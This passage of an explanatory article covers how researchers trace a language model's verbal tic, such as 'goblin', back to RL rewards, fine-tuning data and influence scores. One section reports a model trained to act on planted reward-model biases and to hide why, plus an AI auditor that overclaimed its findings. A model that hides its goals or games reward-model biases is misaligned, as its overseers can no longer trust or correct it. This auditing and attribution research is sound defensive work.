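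A word can spread even without any uplift. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the strange wording that often develops in models' written reasoning when the reward depends on a checkable result, such as a correct answer. Koller proved that this training allows the wording to drift without limit, while SFT does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when the model was learning a kind of reasoning task that its base model could not already do.

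If the score ignores wording, it does nothing to stop an odd word from spreading when that word happens to appear in successful reasoning. An audit that finds no increase in score from the word therefore doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the source. The audit would also miss a judge model that passes on a habit through its scores for unrelated text.

### Why the habit appears in other settings

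The Nerdy reward could affect answers outside the Nerdy prompt because a model uses many of the same parameters to answer different prompts. An update that makes "goblin" more likely under the Nerdy prompt changes those shared parameters, so it could also make the word more likely in ordinary answers unless another part of training penalises it there.

The full equation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* includes this effect. When the model trains on prompt Q′, the probability of answer i to a different prompt Q changes by roughly

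η × π(i | Q) × Σⱼ [π(j | Q′) × K(i, j) × credit(j)].

The sum runs over the answers j to Q′. Credit is how strongly the update favours each answer, and K is how much an update that favours j also favours i. If K were zero, training on one prompt would leave the other unchanged. If K were the same with and without the Nerdy prompt, use of "goblin" would grow by the same factor in both cases, which is close to what OpenAI saw during training.

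OpenAI's live-traffic figures suggest that K depended on the personality. Since growth compounds, dividing the logarithm of the increase under another personality by the logarithm of the 40-fold increase under Nerdy gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect carried over. The estimate is 58% for Quirky, 35% for Friendly and 13% for Default. It assumes that the Nerdy reward was the only influence on the word between the two releases. But mentions fell under Efficient and Professional, so something else probably reduced them, perhaps under Default too.

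The factor π(i | Q) may also help explain, at least loosely, Zhao and colleagues' SFT experiment, in which persona training barely affected answers to other prompts unless the model already mentioned goblins in them. Doubling the odds of a word that appears in 0.1% of answers raises its rate to about 0.2%, while doubling the odds of one that appears in 46% raises its rate to 63%.

The evidence of transfer is better for broad traits than for single words. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. The model also improved on those traits in subject areas that the training had left out. They got much weaker results with two newer models and suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve. How far a rewarded habit spreads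 therefore seems to vary between models, and a result from one open model may not apply to ChatGPT.

The number of tasks that reward the habit also matters. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model of reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to earn reward instead of behaving in ways that happen to earn it. In that model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its main concern is misaligned traits, and it calls for measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

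Variety in training could also help a verbal tic spread. A creature metaphor can fit into an answer about tax, code or gardening, so a score that slightly favours it in all three reinforces the same habit three times. A technical term that scores higher in one subject is reinforced only there. A small uplift in many datasets may therefore deserve more of an investigator's attention than a large one in a single dataset.

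Rewarding one word can also make other words more common. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) distinguishes between training that changes a model's actions and training that changes the motivations behind them. Reinforcing the action of writing "goblin" should mainly make that word more common, while reinforcing a tendency to be whimsical should also increase the use of words that were rare in the rewarded answers. The second effect might explain why OpenAI also found "raccoon" and "pigeon". Tracking equally whimsical words during training, including some that never occur in the rewarded rollouts, would help tell these possibilities apart.

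Finally, some developers deliberately transfer habits between models. Lambert describes a recent method that trains a separate specialist model for each domain, then trains one final model to match the specialists' word probabilities on answers the final model writes itself. He lists DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models among those trained this way. If a specialist had learned to use "goblin" from its own reward, the final model could pick up the word at a stage with no reward score to audit. The investigator would have to go back to the specialist's rollouts to find the score responsible.

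## Can searching the fine-tuning data find the source?

When checkpoints show that a word became more common during supervised fine-tuning, the next step is to look for the example responses that taught it. A text search works well for a fixed word or phrase, but it works badly when the model has learned to react to some feature of the prompt, because the investigator may not know what to search for. Most of the public results come from Tülu 3, a chatbot that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 released the model's data, code and training recipes along with the paper *Tülu 3* (2024).

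### Counting the word in each dataset

Developers assemble SFT data from many datasets, so it helps to know whether one of them supplies most of the uses. Raw counts favour large datasets. A fairer measure is

concentration = (dataset's share of all uses) ÷ (dataset's share of the training text).

A value of 1 means the dataset uses the word as often as the whole mix does. The training text should include only the responses, since SFT usually trains the model to predict only those. A dataset that the model trains on twice should count twice.

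A high concentration can still be innocent, as in this invented search for "goblin".

| Dataset | Share of text | Uses | Concentration | Unneeded uses | Concentration of unneeded uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 5% | 600 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Playful advice | 2% | 150 | 7.5 | 140 | 35 |
| Coding | 40% | 100 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.5 |
| General chat | 53% | 150 | 0.28 | 10 | 0.09 |

Fiction has the most uses of "goblin" and the highest concentration of them, but nearly all are in fantasy stories, where the word belongs. Someone has to read the passages to see that playful advice, which makes up 2% of the text, contains 70% of the unneeded uses.

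The search should then widen to other forms of the word and to related words, as OpenAI did when it expanded its search from goblins to raccoons and pigeons. A thesaurus would not link goblins to pigeons, so a better way to find candidates is to rank the words that became more common in the model's output along with the suspected one. Another option is semantic search, which finds the texts closest in meaning to a query.

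*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces one Tülu 3 behavior to its fine-tuning data with a keyword search alone. The model refused ordinary questions about the iPhone 13, although Apple released the phone two years before the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data. A search for the name found several SFT examples in which the assistant declined to give technical details of the phone. Murray and colleagues conclude that the model should have learned to refuse requests for confidential information, but instead learned to refuse "iPhone 13". Rare names suit keyword search because they return few hits to read.

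They also traced a true verbal tic, the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often puts at the end of its solutions to maths problems. The phrase appears in more than 100,000 of the roughly 940,000 SFT examples, and its use depends heavily on the prompt. When a maths problem came in two numbered parts, 93% of the example responses included it. Counting uses across the whole mix would have hidden the strength of that link.

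To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of this maths data, with the phrase left in or taken out. Models whose SFT data lacked the phrase never wrote it, so pretraining alone didn't produce the habit. Adding examples without the phrase made models write it less often. This is about as completely as a tic can be traced, but the case was easy because the exact phrase appeared in the data a huge number of times.

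### Matching a response to the training text

An investigator can also search the training data for any part of a response, without first choosing a word. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Ai2's OLMo models. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training. A typical response takes about 4.5 seconds because the index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words.

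The tool first finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the data, without crossing from one sentence into the next. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. This favours long stretches and unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the conversation. In one example, it matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

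The random choice makes tics harder to trace because only about one document in 1,900 comes from the fine-tuning stages. If a phrase occurs in 10,000 pretraining documents and 50 fine-tuning examples, ten random hits will include a fine-tuning example only about 5% of the time, even if those 50 examples caused the habit. So it is better to search the fine-tuning data separately.

A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the match as the cause, since the model may have seen the phrase in many other places or assembled it from common parts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) also points out that merging overlapping matches can highlight a passage that never appears in full in the data.

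The lack of a match is also weak evidence that the source is absent from the data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables and functions. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. A creature metaphor worded differently each time would cause the same problem.

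Even a good match may cover the text around a behaviour and miss the behaviour itself. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo 2. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision, which is the part an investigator would mainly want to explain. The difference is partly because the decision is much shorter than the reasoning.

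### When the trigger is in the prompt

Tülu 3 sometimes answers with unrequested code when the prompt uses formal vocabulary, such as "elucidate". Searching the example responses for code would return every legitimate programming answer in the data. Searching them for "elucidate" would also fail, because the word is in the prompts.

Murray and colleagues found about 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, codealpaca. If codealpaca made up a tenth of the mix (an illustrative figure), the concentration, its share of the uses divided by its share of the mix, would be 8.5. The model had evidently learned to treat elaborate wording as a sign that the user wanted code. Counting a word's uses by dataset exposes the link, but only after someone suspects the word. The trigger could also be a prompt's topic, length, language or layout.

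Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find such failures without access to a model's data or parameters. The investigator describes a failure, such as giving code when nobody asked for it. A language model then writes prompts, typically 360 per round, each combining up to five short descriptions of the query, such as "The query is in Russian". A second model scores the tested model's answers from 0 to 100 for how clearly they show the failure. Descriptions that led to high scores are more likely to appear in the next round, and the search usually runs for up to 20 rounds. To look for a tic, the investigator could describe the failure as mentioning a creature when the context doesn't call for one.

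Each search ended with 75 prompts. For Tülu 3, 47% of them produced unrequested code and 85% made the model wrongly contradict the user. These percentages don't measure how often the failures occur in general, because SURF selects prompts that cause them. SURF also found failures in Claude, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, but outsiders can't trace those to their source without the companies' training data.

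### How TURF traces a failure

For Tülu 3, Murray and colleagues could also search the fine-tuning data, using a second tool called TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features). Before any tracing, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt in the SFT data and ten of each response. These descriptions are called attributes, and the 940,000 examples yield about 9.4 million for prompts and as many for responses. Another model converts each attribute into 4,096 numbers that represent its meaning. Murray and colleagues found that converting whole prompts in this way mixed up their subject with their style. A clustering program then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" are in the same group, but the response attributes stay ungrouped.

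TURF then takes one prompt and the faulty response to it, and works in four steps:

1. It identifies the crux, the attribute of the response most responsible for the failure. One language model describes the response in ten attributes without knowing what went wrong, and a second, which does know, picks the three most responsible. TURF traces each of them separately.
2. It retrieves the 1,000 response attributes in the training data that are closest in meaning to the crux.
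3. It looks up the prompts that belong to those responses and counts how often each group of prompt attributes appears among them.
4. It assigns each attribute of the faulty prompt to its nearest group. The attribute whose group has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

The first model is not told the fault because a model that is told tends to restate it, for instance as "didn't follow instructions", which doesn't help find similar training examples.

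In one example, the prompt asked the model to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, but the model gave a long answer with code. The group for prompts that mention a programming concept had 847 hits out of 1,000, the group for Python had 312, and the group for Korean had 3. This suggests that the programming concept led the model to ignore the instruction.

A prompt feature that is common throughout the data will have a high count for almost any crux. For unrequested code, formal vocabulary had 831 hits out of 1,000, which would mean much more if 5% of all prompts were formal than if 80% were. Dividing each count by the group's share of the whole dataset would correct for this. The concentration of "elucidate" in codealpaca provides a separate check in this case.

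TURF also works better for tracing a general behaviour than a single odd word. If a long answer mentions a goblin once, the blind model may leave that out of its ten attributes, and TURF will then trace something else. An investigator who already knows the word could skip the first two steps, collect every example response that contains it, and count how often each group of prompt attributes occurs among those examples to find which kinds of prompt had taught the model to use the word.

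### The Tülu 3 cases and their ablations

A very small part of the data can teach a habit. Only 220 prompts in the SFT data, about one in 4,300, trained Tülu 3 to identify its creator, yet its outputs sometimes named Ai2 as the maker of other companies' chatbots, including Claude. TURF's count for prompts about a model's creator was 212 out of 1,000, which is low compared with 831, but there were few such prompts to find.

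Other habits came from plainly bad examples. In one, the SFT prompt asked how to encourage a child to read, and the response was a short story titled "Alex's Literary Adventure". Many others also answered reasonable questions with fiction, and after training, Tülu 3 did the same in about 8% of its answers to some simple questions. No single word identifies this habit, but a person reading the retrieved examples would recognise it immediately.

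Murray and colleagues tested two other suspected triggers by adding them to prompts. One was LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. It appeared in 23% of the prompts in one maths dataset, which made up 6.8% of the SFT mix, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses used sympy, a software library that Tülu 3 cannot run. Adding LaTeX to new maths problems without changing their meaning made the model use sympy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it invented the library's output.

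The other trigger was the layout of some data-extraction tasks, with headings such as "Context:". When Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 reasoning questions that layout, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its score dropped by 14%. The layout barely affected another model, Qwen2, which makes Tülu 3's own training data a likely cause. Editing a prompt tests whether a feature triggers a behaviour, but it doesn't identify the training examples that led to it.

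Researchers used retraining to test the examples suspected of teaching Tülu 3 to reject true facts. One of the model's training datasets, coconot, has about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented a thing they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example responses correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

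Murray and colleagues trained models with varying numbers of these false-invention examples and of new examples that answered questions about true inventions normally. Either removing the suspected examples or adding the new ones made the model reject fewer true facts. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false ones, so they kept the skill the examples were meant to teach.

In another comparison, the investigators varied the number of false-invention examples with and without the rest of coconot. Without the rest, the model contradicted true facts less often in general. The 250 examples were therefore a cause, but they added to a broader tendency that the model had learned from other data. The investigators would have missed this second source if they had looked only at the retrieved examples.

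The ablations covered only SFT, and TURF searches only SFT data. Murray and colleagues checked three other learned habits after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. The habits became stronger in some cases and weaker in others but generally did not disappear, and no simple rule predicted the changes. The SFT data can therefore explain why a finished model has a habit, but not how strong it is. For example, TURF could have found recycled rollouts containing "goblin" in the SFT data, but not the reward behind them.

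Putting earlier exchanges before the question made Tülu 3 less likely to reject true facts, even when those exchanges contained more rejections. A suspected trigger is therefore best tested first in a fresh conversation with no system prompt.

Counting a word in the training data can reveal a correlation, but testing whether the data caused the model's behavior requires retraining. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in OLMo 3's mid-training data. They treated this as only a correlation until they retrained the model on data with "chicken" in place of "okay" and found that starting an answer with "Chicken" now triggered reasoning too.

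### A blind test with a planted cause

The true source is usually unknown, so it is hard to tell how well searching works. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by creating a known source. At Anthropic, they trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Fine-tuning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide the reason. The model also began acting on the other five, which the fine-tuning had not rewarded.

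Four teams had to explain the model's odd behaviour without being told its cause. Three had the model's parameters and samples of its training data, and all three found the planted documents, after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth could only send prompts to the model. It spent more than 70 hours without finding the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

This suggests that access to the data helps, but the comparison is rough. The fourth team lacked the parameters as well as the data, and its members came from outside Anthropic. The closest match is the team that succeeded in 10 hours, which had the parameters but only questioned the model and searched the data. That comparison includes only one team with the data and one without.

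The 10-hour team found its first planted document by searching for Carlos Mendoza, the name of a fictional person mentioned in a fine-tuning example. The document was about a different Carlos Mendoza. Marks and colleagues think the names matched because their models strongly prefer certain names when they write fiction. The team was about to search for "reward model", which would also have worked.

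The other two successful teams used sparse autoencoders to link suspicious prompts to documents that produced similar activity inside the model. Marks and colleagues later found that a semantic search with the fastest team's prompt would have ranked a planted document 20th, so a team could have succeeded with a much simpler tool.

They also measured how well keyword searches worked. One document in 10,000 was planted, so a reader picking documents at random would have had to read thousands to find one.

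| Keywords | Share of hits that were planted documents |
|---|---|
| "AI model" | 1 in 2 |
| "Python" and "CamelCase" | 1 in 4 |
| "reward hack" | 1 in 7 |
| "concerning behavior" | 1 in 27 |
| "decimal place" and "number" | 1 in 47 |
| "movie" and "recommend" | Fewer than 1 in 400 |

The model had a habit of recommending movies, but keyword searches for this habit mostly returned ordinary text about movies. Semantic search did better, ranking the first planted document 32nd for the query "Recommending popular movies". It usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour rather than a description. Sorting the documents into 1,000 groups by meaning and naming each group required no guess about what to look for. This grouping made the planted documents about ten times easier to find, but that was not enough on its own.

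An AI system can search the data, but it can also overinterpret the results. In a transcript that Anthropic published, Claude audited a model with the same planted cause. A keyword search returned more than 175 matches and led Claude to the invented study described in the documents. A later semantic search uncovered over 25 more behaviours. In its final report, Claude listed 139 behaviours, far more than the 52 planted biases, and attributed them to fabricated material in virtually every field of knowledge. Its earlier explanation, the invented research on reward models, was closer to the truth.

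The game was also easier than tracing a tic, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because the planted documents stated the cause outright. In ordinary fine-tuning data, an example may contain a goblin without any explanation of why the model should mention one. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, found that models were easier to audit when they had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than when they had learned it from example conversations. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since rebuilt the Anthropic model on Llama 3.3 and released it with its training data, so outsiders can test their search tools on a case with a known answer.

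## Which training examples made the word more likely?

A text search can list the fine-tuning examples that contain "goblin", but it can't show which of them changed the model most. Data attribution tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without one example, measure how often it uses the word, and repeat this for every other example. For Tülu 3, that would take about 940,000 training runs. Researchers instead estimate the effect from saved checkpoints, using either gradients or activations (the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes text).

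### The influence score

A gradient has one number per parameter, the rate at which some quantity changes as that parameter increases. The gradient of the log-probability of "goblin" after a given piece of text is the direction to move the parameters in to make "goblin" more likely there. We call this gradient q, for query. Each training example z has its own gradient, g(z), for the log-probability of its text, and training on z moves the parameters in that direction. If q and g(z) point in similar directions, training on z should make "goblin" more likely.

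The rest of the training data limits how far the parameters move. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the training text. At that minimum, the pushes from all the examples cancel out. Giving z a small extra weight ε adds a push of ε × g(z), and the parameters shift until the other examples push back equally hard. The distance depends on the curvature matrix H, which describes how sharply the average loss rises in each direction:

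H × shift = ε × g(z), so shift = ε × H⁻¹ g(z).

Multiplying the shift by q gives the change in the word's log-probability. The influence score is that change per unit of weight:

influence(z) = qᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Removing z from a dataset of N examples corresponds to ε = −1/N, so a positive score predicts that the word would be less likely without z. The formula comes from 1970s statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

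A model with two parameters can show why the curvature matters. Let q be (1, 1), so raising either parameter makes "goblin" more likely at the same rate. Example A has gradient (2, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1.5). The average loss curves upward four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Score | Example A | Example B |
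|---|---|---|
| Plain product, qᵀg | 2 | 1.5 |
| Plain product divided by the lengths of q and g (cosine) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Corrected for curvature, qᵀH⁻¹g | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Corrected, then divided by the corrected length of g | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Example A pushes harder than B, but on a parameter that the rest of the data keeps from changing much. For instance, the first parameter might also affect grammar, which nearly every example depends on, while the second might affect little besides playful comparisons. After the correction, B has three times the influence of A. Dividing by the length of the gradient, as in the second and fourth rows, is a common step that stops a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking.

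The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. In practice, training stops earlier, and many different parameter settings would fit the data about equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score more narrowly, as the response of a model that must stay close to its final parameters. They expect it to miss large reorganisations of the model during training.

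Scoring examples one at a time can also understate their combined effect. Once a model predicts an example almost perfectly, that example's gradient is small. If 500 similar answers taught the model to say "goblin", each may score low, even though removing all 500 would make the word much rarer.

### Choosing the query

The log-probability of "goblin" alone is a poor query, because many examples raise it without having anything to do with goblins. An example that teaches the model to put a noun after "like a little" makes "goblin" more likely there, but also "sock" and most other nouns. It is better to use the difference

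ln P("goblin" | text) − ln P("sock" | text).

A language model gives every token a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing by a total over the whole vocabulary. The total is the same for both words, so it cancels out when their probabilities are compared. If each word is a single token, the difference in log-probability equals the difference in raw scores, and anything that raises both scores equally doesn't change it.

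Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the subtraction helps. They trained small models on the same text with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical feature, so they knew which sentences had taught it. They compared pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For two of the four features, a query with only the correct sentence found much the same training sentences as a query with the difference between the two sentences. For the other two, including the choice of "himself" over "herself", the correct sentence alone wasn't enough.

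The choice of alternative determines what the score measures. Examples that taught creature metaphors in general will score highly if the alternative is "sock", but only examples that favour goblins over other creatures will score highly if it is "raccoon". Since OpenAI found raccoons and pigeons as well as goblins, "sock" is better for finding where the habit came from.

Like the shared-prefix test, both versions would miss examples that taught the model to use similes more often. An investigator could include those by comparing whole endings, such as "in the cache like a little goblin" and "in the cache".

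One piece of text is also too little to support a general claim, so the investigator should average the query over many. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 307 to 462 sentence pairs for each of 15 grammatical constructions. Its formula gives more weight to pairs on which the model's preference is weak, since training data could most easily change those preferences.

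### EK-FAC and LESS

Nobody can compute the full curvature matrix for a large model. With 7 billion parameters, it would have 49 billion billion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces it with something much smaller, in four steps:

1. It treats each layer separately, which ignores any interaction between layers.
2. Within a layer, it computes two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. Combining them approximates the layer's curvature.
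3. The two matrices also supply a set of directions, and EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction again, this time from the layer's actual gradients.
4. It divides the query's gradient along each direction by the curvature plus a constant λ, called damping, which keeps nearly flat directions from producing enormous scores.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about 50 million numbers. Too much damping cancels the correction. With damping λ, the scores in the two-parameter example become 2 ÷ (4 + λ) for A and 1.5 ÷ (1 + λ) for B, so A moves back into first place once λ exceeds 8.

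Even with EK-FAC, the investigator still needs a gradient for every training example. Grosse and colleagues estimate that searching a whole pretraining corpus this way would take as much compute as pretraining. They tried two ways to reduce the work. In one, they scored only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which biases the search towards texts with the same vocabulary. In the other, they compressed the gradients of many queries so that they could score texts against all of them in a single pass through the training data. Fine-tuning data are small enough to search completely, but their study covered only pretraining data.

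Their method can also divide an example's score among its tokens. If a long answer mentions a goblin once, this could show whether the high score came from the sentence with the goblin or from somewhere else.

*LESS* (2024) describes a method for choosing fine-tuning data that needs less computation. The method trains a small set of added parameters and uses only their gradients, which it compresses with a random projection. It compares the query with the training examples at several checkpoints and averages the results. It rescales the gradients as the Adam optimizer does, which makes up for some large differences between parameters, but it doesn't invert a curvature matrix. Models trained on the 5% of data that *LESS* ranked highest beat models trained on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points, and often beat models trained on all the data. The ranking is therefore good at picking a useful batch,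 which is easier than identifying the particular examples behind one word.

### How accurate are the scores?

The obvious test is to retrain a model on different subsets of its data and compare the results with the predictions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes EK-FAC scores as correlating only modestly with retraining. The paper uses EK-FAC as the starting point for a more exact calculation, which takes hundreds of extra steps per query. This calculation raised the rank correlation to about 0.5 in many settings, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, and averaging over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The order of individual examples therefore remains uncertain even with the more exact method.

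Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten training sentences with the highest scores for each query. The share that contained the right grammatical feature reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself". EK-FAC without its third step did best on all four features, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The study took 1,730 GPU-hours, even though its largest training set had only 5.6 billion tokens.

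They also tried BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query. For "himself" and similar words, all of its top results contained the feature. Of their tests, this is the most similar to tracing "goblin", and it suggests that influence scores are the wrong tool for finding examples that contain a known word. They are more useful for ranking those examples after a text search has found them, and for finding influential examples that don't contain the word.

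Many of the apparent misses were related to the query. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself". For words that normally need a negative, such as "ever" and "anymore", about 30% of the correct results contained a different word of this type than the query did. A list of top examples for "goblin" might similarly include a few that mention raccoons.

The method caused some of the misses. When Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts such as capital cities, 22% of the top results were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to dividing by gradient length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. A two-word reply containing "goblin" could rank too high for the same reason.

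Scores for large groups of examples seem more dependable. Dai and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank the sentences in a Wikipedia corpus, set aside those that contained the construction they were studying, removed the top 60,000 of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained. Accuracy on new sentence pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 constructions and in all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. These models had only 67 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot, but it suggests that an investigator should retrain without a few thousand top-ranked examples rather than attribute the habit to the top ten.

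### Comparing activations

A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, while a layer's activations have only a few thousand per token. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used activations to rank preference data. The method uses a probe, a direction in the activations that represents a behaviour.

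They tested it on a behaviour that OLMo 2 7B had learned during DPO. The SFT checkpoint refused harmful requests, but the DPO checkpoint often complied if the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". This behaviour is a kind of compliance rather than a word, but nobody had planted it, which makes the test more realistic than most.

The ranking takes three steps:

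1. **The behaviour vector.** Xiao and Aranguri found 150 prompts on which the DPO checkpoint produced harmful text and the SFT checkpoint did not. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the SFT checkpoint, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the SFT average from the DPO average. The mean of the 150 differences is the behaviour vector, b.
2. **The datapoint vector.** For each preference pair, they did the same with the accepted response minus the rejected one. The result is d.
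3. **The ranking.** They sorted the pairs by cosine similarity, (b · d) ÷ (|b| × |d|), which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This method compares the model's own representations of the training examples, whereas TURF compares written descriptions of them. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused, while in the five lowest-ranked pairs the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied. Adding the vector b to the SFT checkpoint's activations also made the model comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction. The vector had evidently captured this particular behaviour and not harmfulness in general.

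Xiao and Aranguri then edited the data and repeated the DPO training.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Drop all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

Swapping worked better than removal because the edited pairs trained the model to refuse, though it also slightly reduced the model's maths score. The 84% isn't directly comparable with the other figures. Twenty AI models wrote the responses, so dropping four would affect about 37% of the pairs if all contributed equally, compared with 8% for the other two changes. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models, so this result is weak evidence that those particular four caused the behaviour.

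The probe ranked the whole dataset in about 12 hours on an H100 chip, for roughly $30. A version of *LESS* adapted to DPO took 128 hours and cost about $320, and using GPT-5-mini to judge the toxicity of each response cost $500. The probe produced the largest reduction overall, but the other two methods did better when Xiao and Aranguri removed only a small number of pairs.

The $30 doesn't include the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers started with 8,000 and generated 100 responses to each prompt from each checkpoint with the formatting instruction, and another 100 without it. GPT-5-mini had to score all 3.2 million responses, about four times as many as it judged when ranking the dataset. The adapted version of *LESS* used the same 150 prompts, so it depended on this work too.

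For a single word, this part would take much less computation, because a text search can find responses with "goblin" without a judge. But averaging activations over a whole response would nearly erase the effect of a single "goblin". An investigator could instead take pairs of answers that differ only in the image, such as a goblin in one and a lost sock in the other, and average the activations over only those words. The datapoint vectors would need a similar change, such as using the strongest match at any point in the response.

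Xiao and Aranguri succeeded with one behaviour, but that result may not be typical, and they did not test a word. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* later compared such rankings on OLMo fine-tuning data.

### Concept Influence

A probe can also serve as the query in an influence score. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the log-probability of a particular text with the strength of a concept in the model's activations. This strength is v · a(x), where a(x) is the activations at one layer for a text x and v is the direction that represents the concept. The gradient of v · a(x) replaces q in the formula, which is otherwise unchanged.

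A query based on one answer favours training examples that share its incidental wording. Using a direction for a trait as the query is meant to avoid this. In one case, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech laws. The ordinary influence score ranked training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest. With a direction for "evil" as the query, the top examples were about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

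Kowal and colleagues also show how the probe methods relate to influence scores. Leaving out the curvature and the terms that connect activations to parameters reduces the score to roughly

v · [a(training response) − a(the model's own response)].

The projection difference compares a training response with the model's own response. The vector filter is simpler because it leaves out the model's own response. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking is nearly the same as the projection difference, but it uses the rejected response instead of the model's own. A probe can therefore be seen as a rough influence score that ignores curvature, which explains its speed and some of its failures.

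The table gives the times that Kowal and colleagues measured for 1,000 examples, and how long Tülu 3's 940,000 SFT examples would take at the same speeds. The times for the two gradient methods don't include estimating the curvature.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 940,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 15 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 37 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 12.6 days |
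| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 12.7 days |

To compare accuracy, they fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. Concept Influence reduced the "evil" behaviour most reliably. The methods that need less compute did well when the training examples resembled the test questions, as with misaligned opinions, but worse when the link was less direct. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of maths mistakes, which also made the model somewhat more "evil".

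Kowal and colleagues tested the traits "evil" and sycophancy, not a word. The preference for shared wording is less of a problem for "goblin", because the investigator wants to trace the wording itself. However, a direction that represents goblins in general would give high scores to fantasy stories. The investigator should build the direction by contrasting unneeded mentions of goblins with goblins in stories, so that it represents the habit of adding them where they aren't needed.

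### Finding the features behind a word

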